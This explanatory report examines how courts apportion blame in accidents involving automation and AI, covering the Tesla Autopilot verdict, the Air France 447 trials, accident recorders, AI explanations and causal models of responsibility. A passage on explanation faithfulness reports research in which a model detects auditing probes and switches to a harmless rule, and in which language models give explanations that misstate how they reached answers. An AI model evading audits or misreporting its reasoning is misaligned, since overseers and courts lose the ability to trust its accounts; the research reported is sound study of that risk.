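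According to Tesla's motion, she also rejected the claim of bad faith and found that the delay had not harmed the plaintiffs' case. Tesla complains that she nevertheless let the jury hear about the missing data, which it says turned jurors against the company. (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* mentions a finding that Tesla had committed "willful" violations, but that finding came from a separate lawsuit over a 2021 crash, as Electrek's *Judge sanctions Tesla for 'willful' and 'deliberate' violations in fatal crash lawsuit* makes clear.)

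### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, including $70 million for Angulo, whose lawyers had asked for $54 million. Tesla's third came to $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, Insurance Journal reported. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others. Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to The American Bazaar.

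McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, but the jury still assigned him a share of the liability. Because liability was several, the plaintiffs lost whatever part of his $86 million share the settlement did not cover. Under joint and several liability, they could have tried to collect the remainder from Tesla.

Tesla's 33% share of the fault may also limit the punitive damages. Tesla argues that Florida law caps them at three times the compensation a defendant owes, which would be about $128 million. Three times the full $129 million in compensation would be $387 million, well above what the jury awarded. If Tesla is right, a driver's recklessness reduces the manufacturer's punitive damages as well as its share of the compensation.

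Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written with insurers and other trade groups, supports Tesla. It argues that ordinary buyers in 2019 did not expect the three missing features, and that a car that braked for objects outside its lane might brake needlessly and cause a collision behind it. The Chamber also warns that companies will stop adding a safety feature if doing so exposes them to liability for not adding three more. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also back Tesla, and want the court to at least reduce the punitive damages.

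The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the 33% share. Florida allows such awards only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which plaintiffs must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, points out that the plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court had refused to let another family seek punitive damages over Autopilot. Judge Bloom thought that case was different, partly because the family there seemed to have no evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers.

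The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, accepts that responsibility was shared. According to CBT News, he faults Tesla's "reckless and unsafe deployment of its system", not autonomous vehicles as a whole. On this view, Tesla can't put all the blame on a driver's overconfidence when its own marketing encouraged that overconfidence. Tesla replies that McGee never heard the statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that the jury heard at trial. But McGee said he had probably watched videos about the car's features, including one that showed people driving with their hands off the wheel.

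U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Fortune (2025) reported that other carmakers were following the case because they feared that juries would hold them partly to blame even when a driver is reckless.

### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

The Florida jurors could not assign any fault to Autopilot itself, because software can't be liable. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested what people do with blame they would have liked to place on an AI system. They recruited 199 people in the United States as mock jurors and gave each two of four invented cases, about a faked kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business files. All four involved generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, and none concerned engineering.

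In the first phase of the experiment, participants divided the fault among the victim, the company offering the AI, the person using it and the AI system. In the second, the researchers told them that an AI system could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the last, participants learned a rule for turning percentages into money and could change their answers while a calculator showed what each party would pay.

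About 36% of participants gave the AI system some fault in at least one case. Three of them divided the fault over the leaked manuscript identically at first, but moved the AI's 15% in different ways:

| Fault (%) | Victim | AI company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| One participant, without the AI | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Another | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
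| The third | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The first of these participants moved all the AI's fault to the company that offered it. The second divided it among the other parties in proportion to the shares they already had. The third added more fault to the victim and the user combined than the AI had held, and reduced the company's share.

In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), the victim, the user or both received a noticeably larger share than before. Some increase is natural because three shares now had to add up to 100. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this, the victim or the user still gained more than their proportion in 27% of answers. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the injured person can also be blamed and lose compensation as a result.

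The rules about money had little effect on people's answers. In the last phase, 10 of 258 answers (4%) from people who had learned a rule with a threshold crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 (2%) from people who had learned rules without thresholds. Across all groups, answers shifted slightly in the victim's favour. People who crossed the threshold rarely admitted that money had influenced them. One participant lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to restore the compensation, and gave almost the same explanation as before.

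Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could safely make careless companies and users jointly and severally liable for harm from generative AI, because jurors seem unlikely to blame a faultless company just because it has money. Such a rule would help victims when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victims themselves.

The evidence is thin for engineering cases. The participants read short descriptions alone at a computer, while real jurors hear weeks of expert testimony and argue with one another. Many answers were also far from a threshold, so those participants had little reason to change them. Eli Best and John Donohue's 2012 study of actual verdicts found more sensitivity to thresholds. Juries were less likely to assign a victim more than half of the fault in states where doing so would end the claim, although other differences between the states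 might explain that.

### Contracts that move the loss

Companies can agree in advance who will bear a loss by using an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to reimburse another for certain claims. The clause can't take away the victim's claim, but once the victim has been paid, it can override each company's percentage share of the liability.

In the baggage tractor case, the sales contract can change who bears the loss while the court's findings of fault stay the same. Suppose the manufacturer is a large company and the operator a small one that needed the tractors, and the contract makes the operator cover any claim arising from their use. The manufacturer passes its 2 million on to the operator and bears nothing. Now suppose the operator is a huge airport group and the manufacturer a start-up that badly needs its first big customer, so the contract makes the manufacturer cover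 such claims instead. The operator owes 7.5 million as the supervisor's employer and passes all of it on to the manufacturer, which bears 9.5 million in total.

Nguyen and colleagues leave this part of the problem to contract law, because the company that offers an AI product and the developer of the model inside it are usually both corporations that can negotiate. This assumption is realistic for a carmaker and a large AI laboratory, but less so for a small engineering firm that clicks "accept" on a developer's standard terms.

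Such clauses can put the risk on whichever company can insure it most cheaply, and they may save years of litigation over each party's share of liability. The party that takes on the risk can also ask for a better price if it has the bargaining power. But a developer that has passed on every claim has less reason to pay for tests, even though it may be the only party able to fix the model.

An indemnity is also useful only if the company that gave it can pay. If the small operator goes bankrupt, the manufacturer has to bear the loss itself, so careful buyers and sellers require each other to carry insurance. Most American states restrict clauses in construction contracts that make one firm pay for another's negligence. Under the EU directive, by contrast, a manufacturer that has agreed not to seek recourse against the small company that supplied its software has to keep that promise, even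 if the software was defective.

### Why nobody can measure the percentages

If the jury was right about Tesla, the crash that killed Benavides on Card Sound Road would not have happened without both a driver who wasn't looking and a car that let him rely on it. Causation alone therefore gives no reason to set Tesla's share at 33% rather than 20% or 50%.

Better data could show how much difference each factor made, but not how careless each party was. As an invented example, suppose a simulator showed that a watchful driver would have avoided the Tahoe every time, and that a camera-based monitor would have made an inattentive driver look up in time in six runs out of ten. If McGee had instead fainted, and the monitor would have stopped the car just as often, the simulator's results would be the same. But a driver who faints without warning has not been careless, and a jury would probably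 put little or no fault on him. Researchers have proposed numerical degrees of responsibility based on causation, which would have the same problem.

Courts weigh carelessness as well as causal contribution. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement on apportionment, juries should consider the nature of each party's conduct, including how aware the party was of the risk, and the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. The Restatement doesn't specify how to weigh one factor against the other. The comparison is even more awkward when one party is strictly liable, as Tesla was, because the jury has to compare a person's recklessness with a product's defect.

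In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a Scottish case that didn't involve automation, a 13-year-old girl stepped out from behind a school minibus and a car hit her. The driver had been going too fast and had not allowed for children crossing. The trial judge put 90% of the responsibility on the girl. Working from the same findings about what had happened, an appeal court reduced her share to 70%, and the UK Supreme Court reduced it to 50% by three votes to two.

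## What accident records and AI explanations can prove in court

The judges in *Jackson v Murray* agreed on what had happened but still assigned different percentages of blame. After most accidents the parties dispute the facts as well. Engineers can do a good deal to reduce those disputes by fitting machines with recorders and trying to make AI systems explain their outputs. The crash of Air France flight 447 is a good test of how much recordings help a court, because investigators recovered detailed ones and French judges were still disagreeing about guilt 15 years later.

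### What recorders and logs capture

Airliners carry a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed, altitude and the position of the controls, and a cockpit voice recorder. Cars have a simpler device, which in the United States typically stores speed, accelerator and brake readings from the five seconds before a crash. Regulators decided in December 2024 to extend this to 20 seconds. Under UN Regulation 157, a car that can keep itself in its lane without the driver's attention must also record when the system switched on or off and when it signalled the driver to take over. This record can show whether the driver or the system was in control, but not why the system steered as it did.

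An AI log would need much more. To reproduce the mistake in the landing accident, investigators would want the camera images, the exact version of the model, its settings and outputs, the alerts and the pilot's actions, all timed by the same clock. One second of uncompressed high-definition video takes up about 190 megabytes, while a flight data recorder that stores 1,024 twelve-bit values a second needs only about 140 megabytes for 25 hours. Compression shrinks the video but can remove small details that affected the model's output.

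Even with all this data, investigators may be unable to reproduce an error if the operator rented the model over the internet, because developers regularly update and retire such models.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically for as long as they are in use (Article 12). The logs must help people spot dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in service. The Act doesn't specify what the logs must contain, except for remote biometric identification such as face recognition, where they must include the times of use, the database, the input that produced a match and the people who checked it. The maker of an industrial machine could therefore argue that it only has to log decisions and alarms, not the images behind them. Developers and operators must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets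 a different period. These duties won't apply before December 2027.

Keeping logs for six months may not be enough for litigation. A product liability claim in the EU can arise years after the product's sale, and Air France 447's recorders spent 23 months on the seabed. Suppose the AI-operated crane at the steelworks drops its load in December, after a series of near misses in the spring. The log from the day of the accident will exist, but the steelworks may have lawfully deleted the spring logs that would prove it knew about the danger.

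### The last minutes of Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its autopilot and flight-control computers followed rules that engineers had written and did not use machine learning.

For almost two years after an Air France Airbus A330 crashed at sea, investigators had little besides floating debris and 24 automatic maintenance messages. The messages indicated conflicting speed readings, according to *Accident to the Airbus A330 registered F-GZCP operated by Air France*, the case page of the French air accident investigation agency, BEA. In April 2011 a search team found the wreck at a depth of 3,900 metres. Within three days of the recorders reaching Paris, the agency had read 1,300 types of measurement and two hours of cockpit audio from them.

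The sequence below comes from BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose.

| Minutes and seconds after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Ice has probably blocked the speed sensors. The copilot in the right-hand seat takes the controls and raises the nose |
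| 0:11 | The other copilot says they have lost the speed readings |
| 0:31 | The speed on the left-hand display becomes valid again |
| 0:46 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The pilot selects full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
| 1:37 | The captain returns from a rest break. Within seconds the warning stops, although the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| About 2:12 | The pilot lowers the nose, and the warning soon starts again |
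| 4:23 | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea |

The stall warning worked as designed. The computers treated the airflow angle as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst and started again when the pilot responded correctly. Neither copilot ever mentioned the warning.

The recordings lack information that matters for judging the crew. The copilot at the controls sat on the right, but the recorder stored only the speeds shown on the left-hand display and on a standby instrument. It also didn't store the position of the flight director bars, which show a pilot where to point the aircraft. BEA thinks the bars may have led the crew to believe they were acting correctly, but it had to reconstruct what the bars would have shown. It recommended a camera facing the instrument panel, and noted that ten years of similar recommendations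 had brought no real progress.

### Four decisions about the same flight

On 16 May 2011, a day after BEA finished reading the recorders, *Le Figaro* reported that the first data would exonerate Airbus. The agency protested that nobody could draw conclusions yet.

The criminal courts took much longer. According to a summary from the Paris appeal court (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), investigating judges dismissed the case in August 2019, but other judges reversed the dismissal in May 2021 and sent Airbus and Air France to trial for involuntary manslaughter. The trial court acquitted both in April 2023. The appeal court convicted them on 21 May 2026 and fined each the maximum of €225,000, which Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) equates to a few minutes of either company's revenue.

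Both courts found the companies negligent. In 2023 the trial judge, Sylvie Daunis, said that Airbus should have replaced a type of speed probe involved in earlier incidents and combined reports from several airlines to see the wider pattern. She also said that Air France should have reminded its pilots about those incidents. But Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023) reports that "a probable causal link" was not enough to prove a crime. The companies remained liable for compensation under civil law.

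The appeal court's list of Airbus's faults was somewhat different. According to Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), Airbus:

- had not given crews a cockpit message explaining where the failure came from;
- had not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident;
- had rated the loss of speed readings as "major" when a rating of "hazardous" could have grounded the aircraft;
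- had been slow to inform airlines.

Air France had not trained its crews adequately for this failure or learned enough from similar incidents in 2008 and 2009. The court found that each fault had made an indirect but certain contribution to the crash, and rejected the defence that the pilots' errors had broken the causal chain. According to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the trial court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred".

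The courts largely agreed about what happened on the flight and that the companies had been careless, but not about whether that carelessness caused the crash. Part of the disagreement is about how the same pilots would have reacted if they had had better training and a clearer display. Researchers could estimate this by testing other crews in a simulator. If eight crews out of ten recovered, that would be good evidence that training mattered. But the crew of flight 447 might have been among the other 20%, and a judge would still have to decide whether 80% amounts to certainty.

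The rest of the courts' disagreement seems to be legal. Under French law, a company can be guilty of manslaughter if its negligence helped create the situation that made the deaths possible, as long as that contribution is certain. Proving this can be easier than proving that the crew would have survived without the negligence. The appeal court used that wording for every fault and treated the pilots' mistakes as events within the situation the negligence had helped create. The trial court required a definite link between the negligence and the loss of the aircraft.

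The evidence for most of the companies' faults was in training programmes, incident reports and risk ratings from before the flight, so the recorders could not have contained it. Some of that evidence favoured the defence. Airbus and Air France had begun replacing the probes, and the first modified aircraft was ready two days before the crash. BEA found that EASA had reviewed the icing incidents, confirmed the severity rating and decided not to make the replacement compulsory.

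Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, which reviews points of law. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) stresses that the conviction contradicts both the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. A lawyer for the families told Reuters that the case could lead to a third full trial, in which judges would hear the same recordings again. Newsday (2026) reported that a French pilots' union welcomed the conviction because the union thought holding the pilots solely responsible was unacceptable.

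### Why safety investigators don't assign blame

The crash investigators finished in 2012 without finding anyone liable, because assigning liability was not their job. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international standard for air accident investigations. That standard, Annex 13, makes preventing accidents their sole purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) likewise forbids investigators to apportion blame or liability.

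Accident investigators look for anything that could prevent a repeat, whether or not anybody was at fault. They can recommend a better stall warning without deciding that the old one was negligently designed. ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) warns that the "causal factors" in some investigations are quite different from legal causes, and that investigators sometimes have to rely on hypotheses.

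Investigators also need people to talk to them. A captain who expects a prosecutor to read the interview has good reason to withhold information that could prevent another fatal accident. ICAO therefore protects cockpit voice recordings from the moment of an accident, no matter who holds them, and protects witness statements while investigators hold them. It does not give flight data the same protection after an accident. EU law also restricts the use of flight data, unless identifying details are removed or the data is disclosed under secure procedures. Under both sets of rules, a court or another designated authority can order disclosure if the benefits outweigh the harm to present and future investigations.

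Countries also differ on whether the investigators' report can be evidence. American law does not allow the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in claims for damages. In *Rogers v Hoyle*, the English courts let the family of a passenger killed in a biplane crash use the official report as evidence.

ICAO's argument depends on how people are likely to behave, and the manual gives little data on how often witnesses have withheld information. But the dispute over cockpit cameras suggests that the danger is real. Pilots' unions have opposed the cameras for years, partly because they fear the footage will be misused, and this may be one reason no camera recorded what the copilot saw on flight 447. Their fear has some basis, since in October 2011 a French book published part of the cockpit transcript, including personal conversations that, according to BEA, had no bearing on the crash.

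AI developers could react in the same way. If logs were mainly useful to people suing them, developers would be tempted to record only what the law requires, and their engineers would avoid putting doubts in writing. The developer's warning about unusual lighting in the landing accident is the sort of message a cautious lawyer might advise against sending.

Keeping everything secret would be worse for victims, who would have to rely on the companies' own accounts. A sensible compromise, close to ICAO's, is to give courts the measurements but protect what people tell investigators. This could also work for AI. Courts would get the model's inputs and outputs, while safety interviews with its engineers would be protected. But outside transport, many industries have no independent agency to conduct such interviews.

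### How AI explanations work

A log of the landing accident would contain the images and the model's answer. Explanation methods try to identify what in the images led to that answer.

One common type, feature attribution, gives each part of the input a share of the credit for the output. Suppose the landing model gives a strip of tarmac a score between 0 and 1, and treats anything above 0.5 as a runway. On the night of the accident, the taxiway had the new bright lights and was also wet from rain. Engineers edit the image to remove one or both of these features and run the model again, with these invented results:

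| | Dry taxiway | Wet taxiway |
|---|---|---|
| Old lights | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| New lights | 0.40 | 0.90 |

SHAP, a popular attribution method, adds the features in every possible order and averages each feature's effect. The lights raise the score by 0.30 if the engineers add them first and by 0.70 if they add them after the rain, an average of 0.50. The rain raises it by 0.10 if added first and by 0.50 if added second, an average of 0.30. The two averages add up to the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

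A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change to the input that would have led to a different answer. Here, either of two simple changes would have made the model reject the taxiway. The score would have been 0.20 with the old lights and 0.40 on a dry taxiway. Both explanations are accurate, but the truck driver's lawyer will talk about the lights, which somebody could have tested, and the manufacturer's lawyer will talk about the rain.

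The shares also depend on what the engineers compare the accident with. If they compare it with an ordinary wet night, the rain is the same in both cases, so the lights' share is 100 percent. Formal models of causation handle overlapping causes more rigorously, but somebody still has to choose the comparison.

### Whether the explanations match the model

Engineers can test two features exhaustively, but a real image has millions of pixels, so practical explanation methods take shortcuts. Their results may not reflect what the model did. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues erased what image classifiers had learned by scrambling their internal settings. Some widely used explanation methods still highlighted almost the same parts of each picture, so they were a poor guide to what the model had learned.

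A dishonest developer could also rig an explanation. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how, with a program that used only race to predict whether defendants would reoffend. SHAP and a similar method called LIME test a model by feeding it artificial inputs. The program detected most of these inputs and switched to a harmless rule, so the explanations often pointed to irrelevant features. A court should be wary of an explanation from a defendant that won't let outside experts run the model.

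A language model's written explanation of its answer may look more useful to a jury, but it is another output and can be wrong about how the model reached that answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models a set of example questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then often chose (A) for new questions where it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. The model estimated the sum and worked out the last digit separately, but when the researchers asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as taught in school.

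Reruns like those in the table are better evidence because the other side's experts, if they have the model, can repeat them and try inputs that the defendant did not choose.

### What a true explanation leaves open

Suppose the experts on both sides agree that the model would have rejected the taxiway if the airport had kept its old lights. Their agreement doesn't prove that the system was defective, because that depends on how safe a landing system should be, and one output is weak evidence of how often the model fails. To decide whether the developer was careless, a court also needs to know what the developer had learned from earlier tests and what further tests would have cost.

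Even a detailed log of what Uber's system did in the Tempe crash could not settle whether the company's safety planning was poor enough to be a crime.

Explanations are more useful when they reveal a fault that will recur. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an image classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright tag that appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs in its training data. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. If an explanation showed that the landing model recognised runways mostly by brightness, the truck driver could argue that the whole design was weak and that the developer should have noticed. The explanation wouldn't prove carelessness, but the driver's lawyers could use it to decide which test reports to ask for.

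### The case for keeping records anyway

A log that points to the model's mistake may decide whether an injured person can afford to bring a claim. Without it, the truck driver's experts would have to reconstruct the approach from radar tracks and witness statements before they could show that the model had made a mistake. The log would let them spend that time working out who should have prevented it.

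Records can also expose concealment or error, as in *Benavides v. Tesla*, where the plaintiffs' experts recovered crash data that Tesla had said it could not find. The British Post Office scandal shows what can happen when only one side has the records. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local branches after Horizon, a conventional accounting system, reported money missing. The law presumed that computers were working properly unless evidence showed otherwise. Horizon's supplier, Fujitsu, kept a log of known errors, but the Post Office resisted disclosing it when branch managers sued. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls.

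A good record of an accident also helps an innocent operator or supervisor. If the crane's log shows that the supervisor pressed the stop button in time and the crane kept moving, the supervisor has a strong defence.

However, a recorder can share the faults of the machine it monitors. In 2010, American regulators examined the recorders of 58 Toyotas whose drivers had complained of sudden acceleration, and found no sign of braking in 35 of them, which suggested that many drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. But in *Bookout v. Toyota* (2013), an Oklahoma jury held the company liable for a fatal crash after a software expert, Michael Barr, described serious flaws in the car's conventional throttle software. Barr has also argued that the recorder in some Toyotas could misrecord the driver's actions. An AI system's log is more convincing if it comes from separate hardware that a fault in the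 AI cannot affect.

### Who holds the data and who can read it

After an air crash in the EU, the chief investigator has immediate access to and control over the flight recorders. If prosecutors open their own inquiry, they may send an official to accompany the recorders, but the investigator keeps custody. This prevents any company involved from deciding what the others may see.

Car data is less independent. A 2015 US federal law makes the data in a car's event recorder the property of the owner or lessee, but the manufacturer often holds the much richer data that the car sends to the company's servers. In the landing accident, the airline might have the logs, the manufacturer the camera software, and the developer the model and its training data. None of them could replay the error alone, and each would have a reason to delay helping the others. The EU's new product liability rules at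 least penalise a defendant that withholds evidence.

The AI Act adds some protection against tampering. After a serious incident, the developer of a high-risk system must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might affect later analysis of the causes (Article 73). The Act also creates a right to an explanation (Article 86), but only for people affected by certain AI-assisted decisions, such as the refusal of a loan, so it would not help the truck driver.

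Even with full access, interpreting the data takes time and expertise. The French investigators read flight 447's recorders in three days but took almost 14 more months to publish their final report. They needed pilots, a doctor and a specialist in cognitive science to study the crew's behaviour. In the Toyota litigation, Barr's team spent more than a year examining source code in a secure room. Few injured people could pay for that themselves. A trained model is harder to interpret than source code because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers rather than rules a programmer wrote, and the people who understand it best usually work for the developer.

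Aviation authorities could reduce investigators' dependence on developers by requiring manufacturers to deposit a sealed copy of every certified model and the software needed to run it. Investigators could then replay a landing themselves, and a judge could let the victims' experts do the same.

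## Calculating responsibility with causal models

An investigator who can replay an accident can also change one thing at a time and see whether the accident still happens. Some computer scientists want to use this kind of reasoning to calculate how responsible each party was. Most of them build on a definition of causation that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl set out in *Causes and Explanations* (2005), partly because courts often need to establish "cause in fact" before deciding who is responsible. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) still calls this the most influential account, but notes that some authors doubt one definition can fit every case.

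### A model of an accident

Suppose three protections, each from a different supplier, keep an airliner from flying into the ground. The autopilot follows the majority, so two working protections are enough. If at least two fail and the pilot does not recover the aircraft, it crashes. On one flight, all three fail and the pilot does not recover the aircraft, so it crashes.

A structural causal model represents the accident as a set of variables and equations. An investigator can use them to work out what would have happened if something had been different. *F*₁, *F*₂ and *F*₃ each represent one protection, with a value of 1 if it failed and 0 if it worked. *R* is 1 if the pilot recovered, and *A* is 1 if the aircraft crashed.

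*A* = 1 if *F*₁ + *F*₂ + *F*₃ ≥ 2 and *R* = 0; otherwise *A* = 0

The modeller treats whatever made the protections fail, such as ice or a software bug, as given background. Only variables inside the model can be causes.

The equations work in one direction, as Halpern (2014) explains in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, a guide to the method and how it compares with legal tests. Repairing two protections would prevent the crash, but preventing the crash in some other way would not repair them. To find out what would have happened if the first protection had worked, the investigator sets *F*₁ to 0, leaves the other equations unchanged and recalculates *A*.

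### Why the but-for test is not enough

If any one of the three protections had worked, the aircraft would still have crashed because the other two would have failed, so no single supplier's failure is a but-for cause. The pilot's failure to recover is a but-for cause, because recovery would have saved the aircraft. A court that used only the but-for test would have to conclude that the pilot alone caused the crash.

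Lawyers can address this problem with the NESS test, developed by the legal scholar Richard Wright. Under this test, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The first two failures and the pilot's failure to recover were together sufficient for the crash, but they would not have been sufficient without the first failure, so the first supplier's failure is a cause. Halpern objects that the test never defines "sufficient", which becomes a problem when one cause produces the harm before another can.

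In an example Halpern takes from Wright, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. Pamela would have died of the poison anyway, so David's shot isn't a but-for cause of her death. Almost everyone would still say that David, not Claire, killed her.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for question but allow the investigator to ask it in slightly different circumstances. In a model *M* with background *u*, *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome *φ* under these conditions:

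1. *X* = *x* and *φ* both happened.
2. The investigator can divide the variables into a group *Z*, which contains *X* and the steps leading from it to the outcome, and a group *W*, which contains the rest, and can find values *x*′ and *w* that make both of these statements true:
   - (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] ¬*φ*. With *W* set to *w*, changing *X* prevents the outcome.
   - (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*, *W*′ ← *w*, *Z*′ ← *z*₀] *φ*, for every part *W*′ of *W* and *Z*′ of *Z*. With *X* unchanged, the outcome still happens, even if the investigator changes only some of *W* and puts some of the steps in *Z* back to their actual values, *z*₀.
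3. *X* contains nothing superfluous, so dropping a match and sneezing can't together be the cause of a fire.

The symbol ⊨ means the statement after it is true in the model. An arrow means the investigator sets a variable to a value, and ¬*φ* means the outcome does not happen.

To test whether the first protection's failure caused the crash, the investigator supposes that the second protection worked. That leaves two failed protections, and repairing the first would then prevent the crash. The first failure is therefore an actual cause, and so are the other two failures.

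The second statement under condition 2 excludes Claire. If David had not fired, the poison would have mattered. But the poison did not in fact take effect, and if the investigator keeps that step as it was, Pamela survives. This works only if the model has a variable for whether the poison took effect while Pamela was alive.

### Degrees of responsibility

Under this definition, something either is a cause or isn't. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, added a score:

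degree of responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the factor became decisive. A factor that isn't a cause scores 0.

The main example is an election with 11 voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote decided the election, so *k* is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

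Each protection would have prevented the airliner crash only if one other protection had also worked, so each scores 1/2. The pilot scores 1 because the pilot's recovery would have prevented the crash without any other change.

These scores add up to 2.5, so they aren't shares of a whole. A supplier's score also depends on whether other suppliers failed. If only two protections had failed, each of those two suppliers would have scored 1. The third supplier's failure halves their scores, although those two did nothing differently. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that standard American tort law often takes the opposite view, that a wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't shrink because somebody else was also a cause.

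### How the choice of variables moves the blame

The pilot's lawyer might treat the pilot's reaction as part of the background, arguing that everyone knows pilots sometimes fail to recover. The pilot's score would then disappear, because something in the background can't be a cause. The table shows how this and two other changes affect the scores. In the last row, the airline had not trained the pilot for such a failure, and the pilot would have recovered with training. The final column gives the pilot's percentage of the total if the scores are treated as shares.

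| Variables in the model | Suppliers | Pilot | Airline | Pilot's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three protections and the pilot | 1/2 each | 1 | – | 40% |
| Three protections only | 1/2 each | – | – | 0% |
| Protections merged into one variable, and the pilot | 1 together | 1 | – | 50% |
| Three protections, the pilot and training | 1/2 each | 1 | 1 | 29% |

The crash is the same in every row. If the scores determined damages for a loss of 10 million, the pilot would owe between nothing and 5 million, depending on how someone drew the model. Chockler and Halpern don't suggest using the scores this way.

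Who counts as a cause may depend even on the range of values that a variable can take. Halpern discusses another of Wright's examples, in which one factory discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, when 14 are enough to cause injury. The first factory is a but-for cause. If the first factory could discharge only 15 units or nothing, the second is not a cause, because its 13 units were neither needed nor enough. But if the first factory could also have discharged 4 units, the second factory's 13 would have been needed to cause injury in that case, so the second factory becomes a cause with a score of 1/2.

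Halpern regards this dependence on the model as an advantage. When a drunk 18-year-old dies in a crash, a road engineer may focus on the sharp bend and a politician on the drinking age, and both may learn something useful. This is a good argument for using such models to prevent accidents, but it helps a defendant less, because a court has to choose one model or find another way to decide.

Another kind of calculation does produce shares. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (2026) considers a person with cancer who both smoked and worked with asbestos. Background causes get a share equal to the risk without either exposure divided by the risk with both. If those risks were 1% and 10%, the background share would be 10%. Smoking and asbestos divide the rest, with the larger share going to whichever is more dangerous alone. This method suits diseases,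 because researchers can estimate the risks from large populations, but no such statistics exist for a unique crash. The shares also measure contributions to risk rather than fault.

### Degrees of blame

The degree of responsibility takes no account of what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting. The calculation lists the situations the person thought possible, works out the responsibility score in each, multiplies it by the situation's probability and adds up the results:

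degree of blame = Σ (degree of responsibility in a situation) × (probability of that situation)

They give the example of ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle holds a live bullet but not which one. The marksman who fired the live bullet has a responsibility score of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thought all ten rifles were equally likely to hold the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

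Suppose a mechanic switches off the airliner's first protection before a flight. The mechanic thinks that each of the other two has an independent 10% chance of failing and that the pilot has a 20% chance of not recovering.

- The chance that exactly one of the others fails and the pilot does not recover is 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.036. The mechanic would then score 1.
- The chance that both fail and the pilot does not recover is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. The mechanic would then score 1/2.

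The degree of blame is 0.036 + 0.001 = 0.037. But suppose the mechanic had failed to read a maintenance bulletin warning that each of the other protections had a 50% chance of failing. For someone who had read it, the same calculation gives a degree of blame of 0.125, more than three times as high.

Lawyers would see this as a dispute about what the mechanic should have known. The formula gives a result for either state of knowledge, but it can't determine which one the court should use. Chockler and Halpern make the same point about a doctor who overlooks a drug's well-documented side effects, and leave lawyers to argue which state of knowledge counts.

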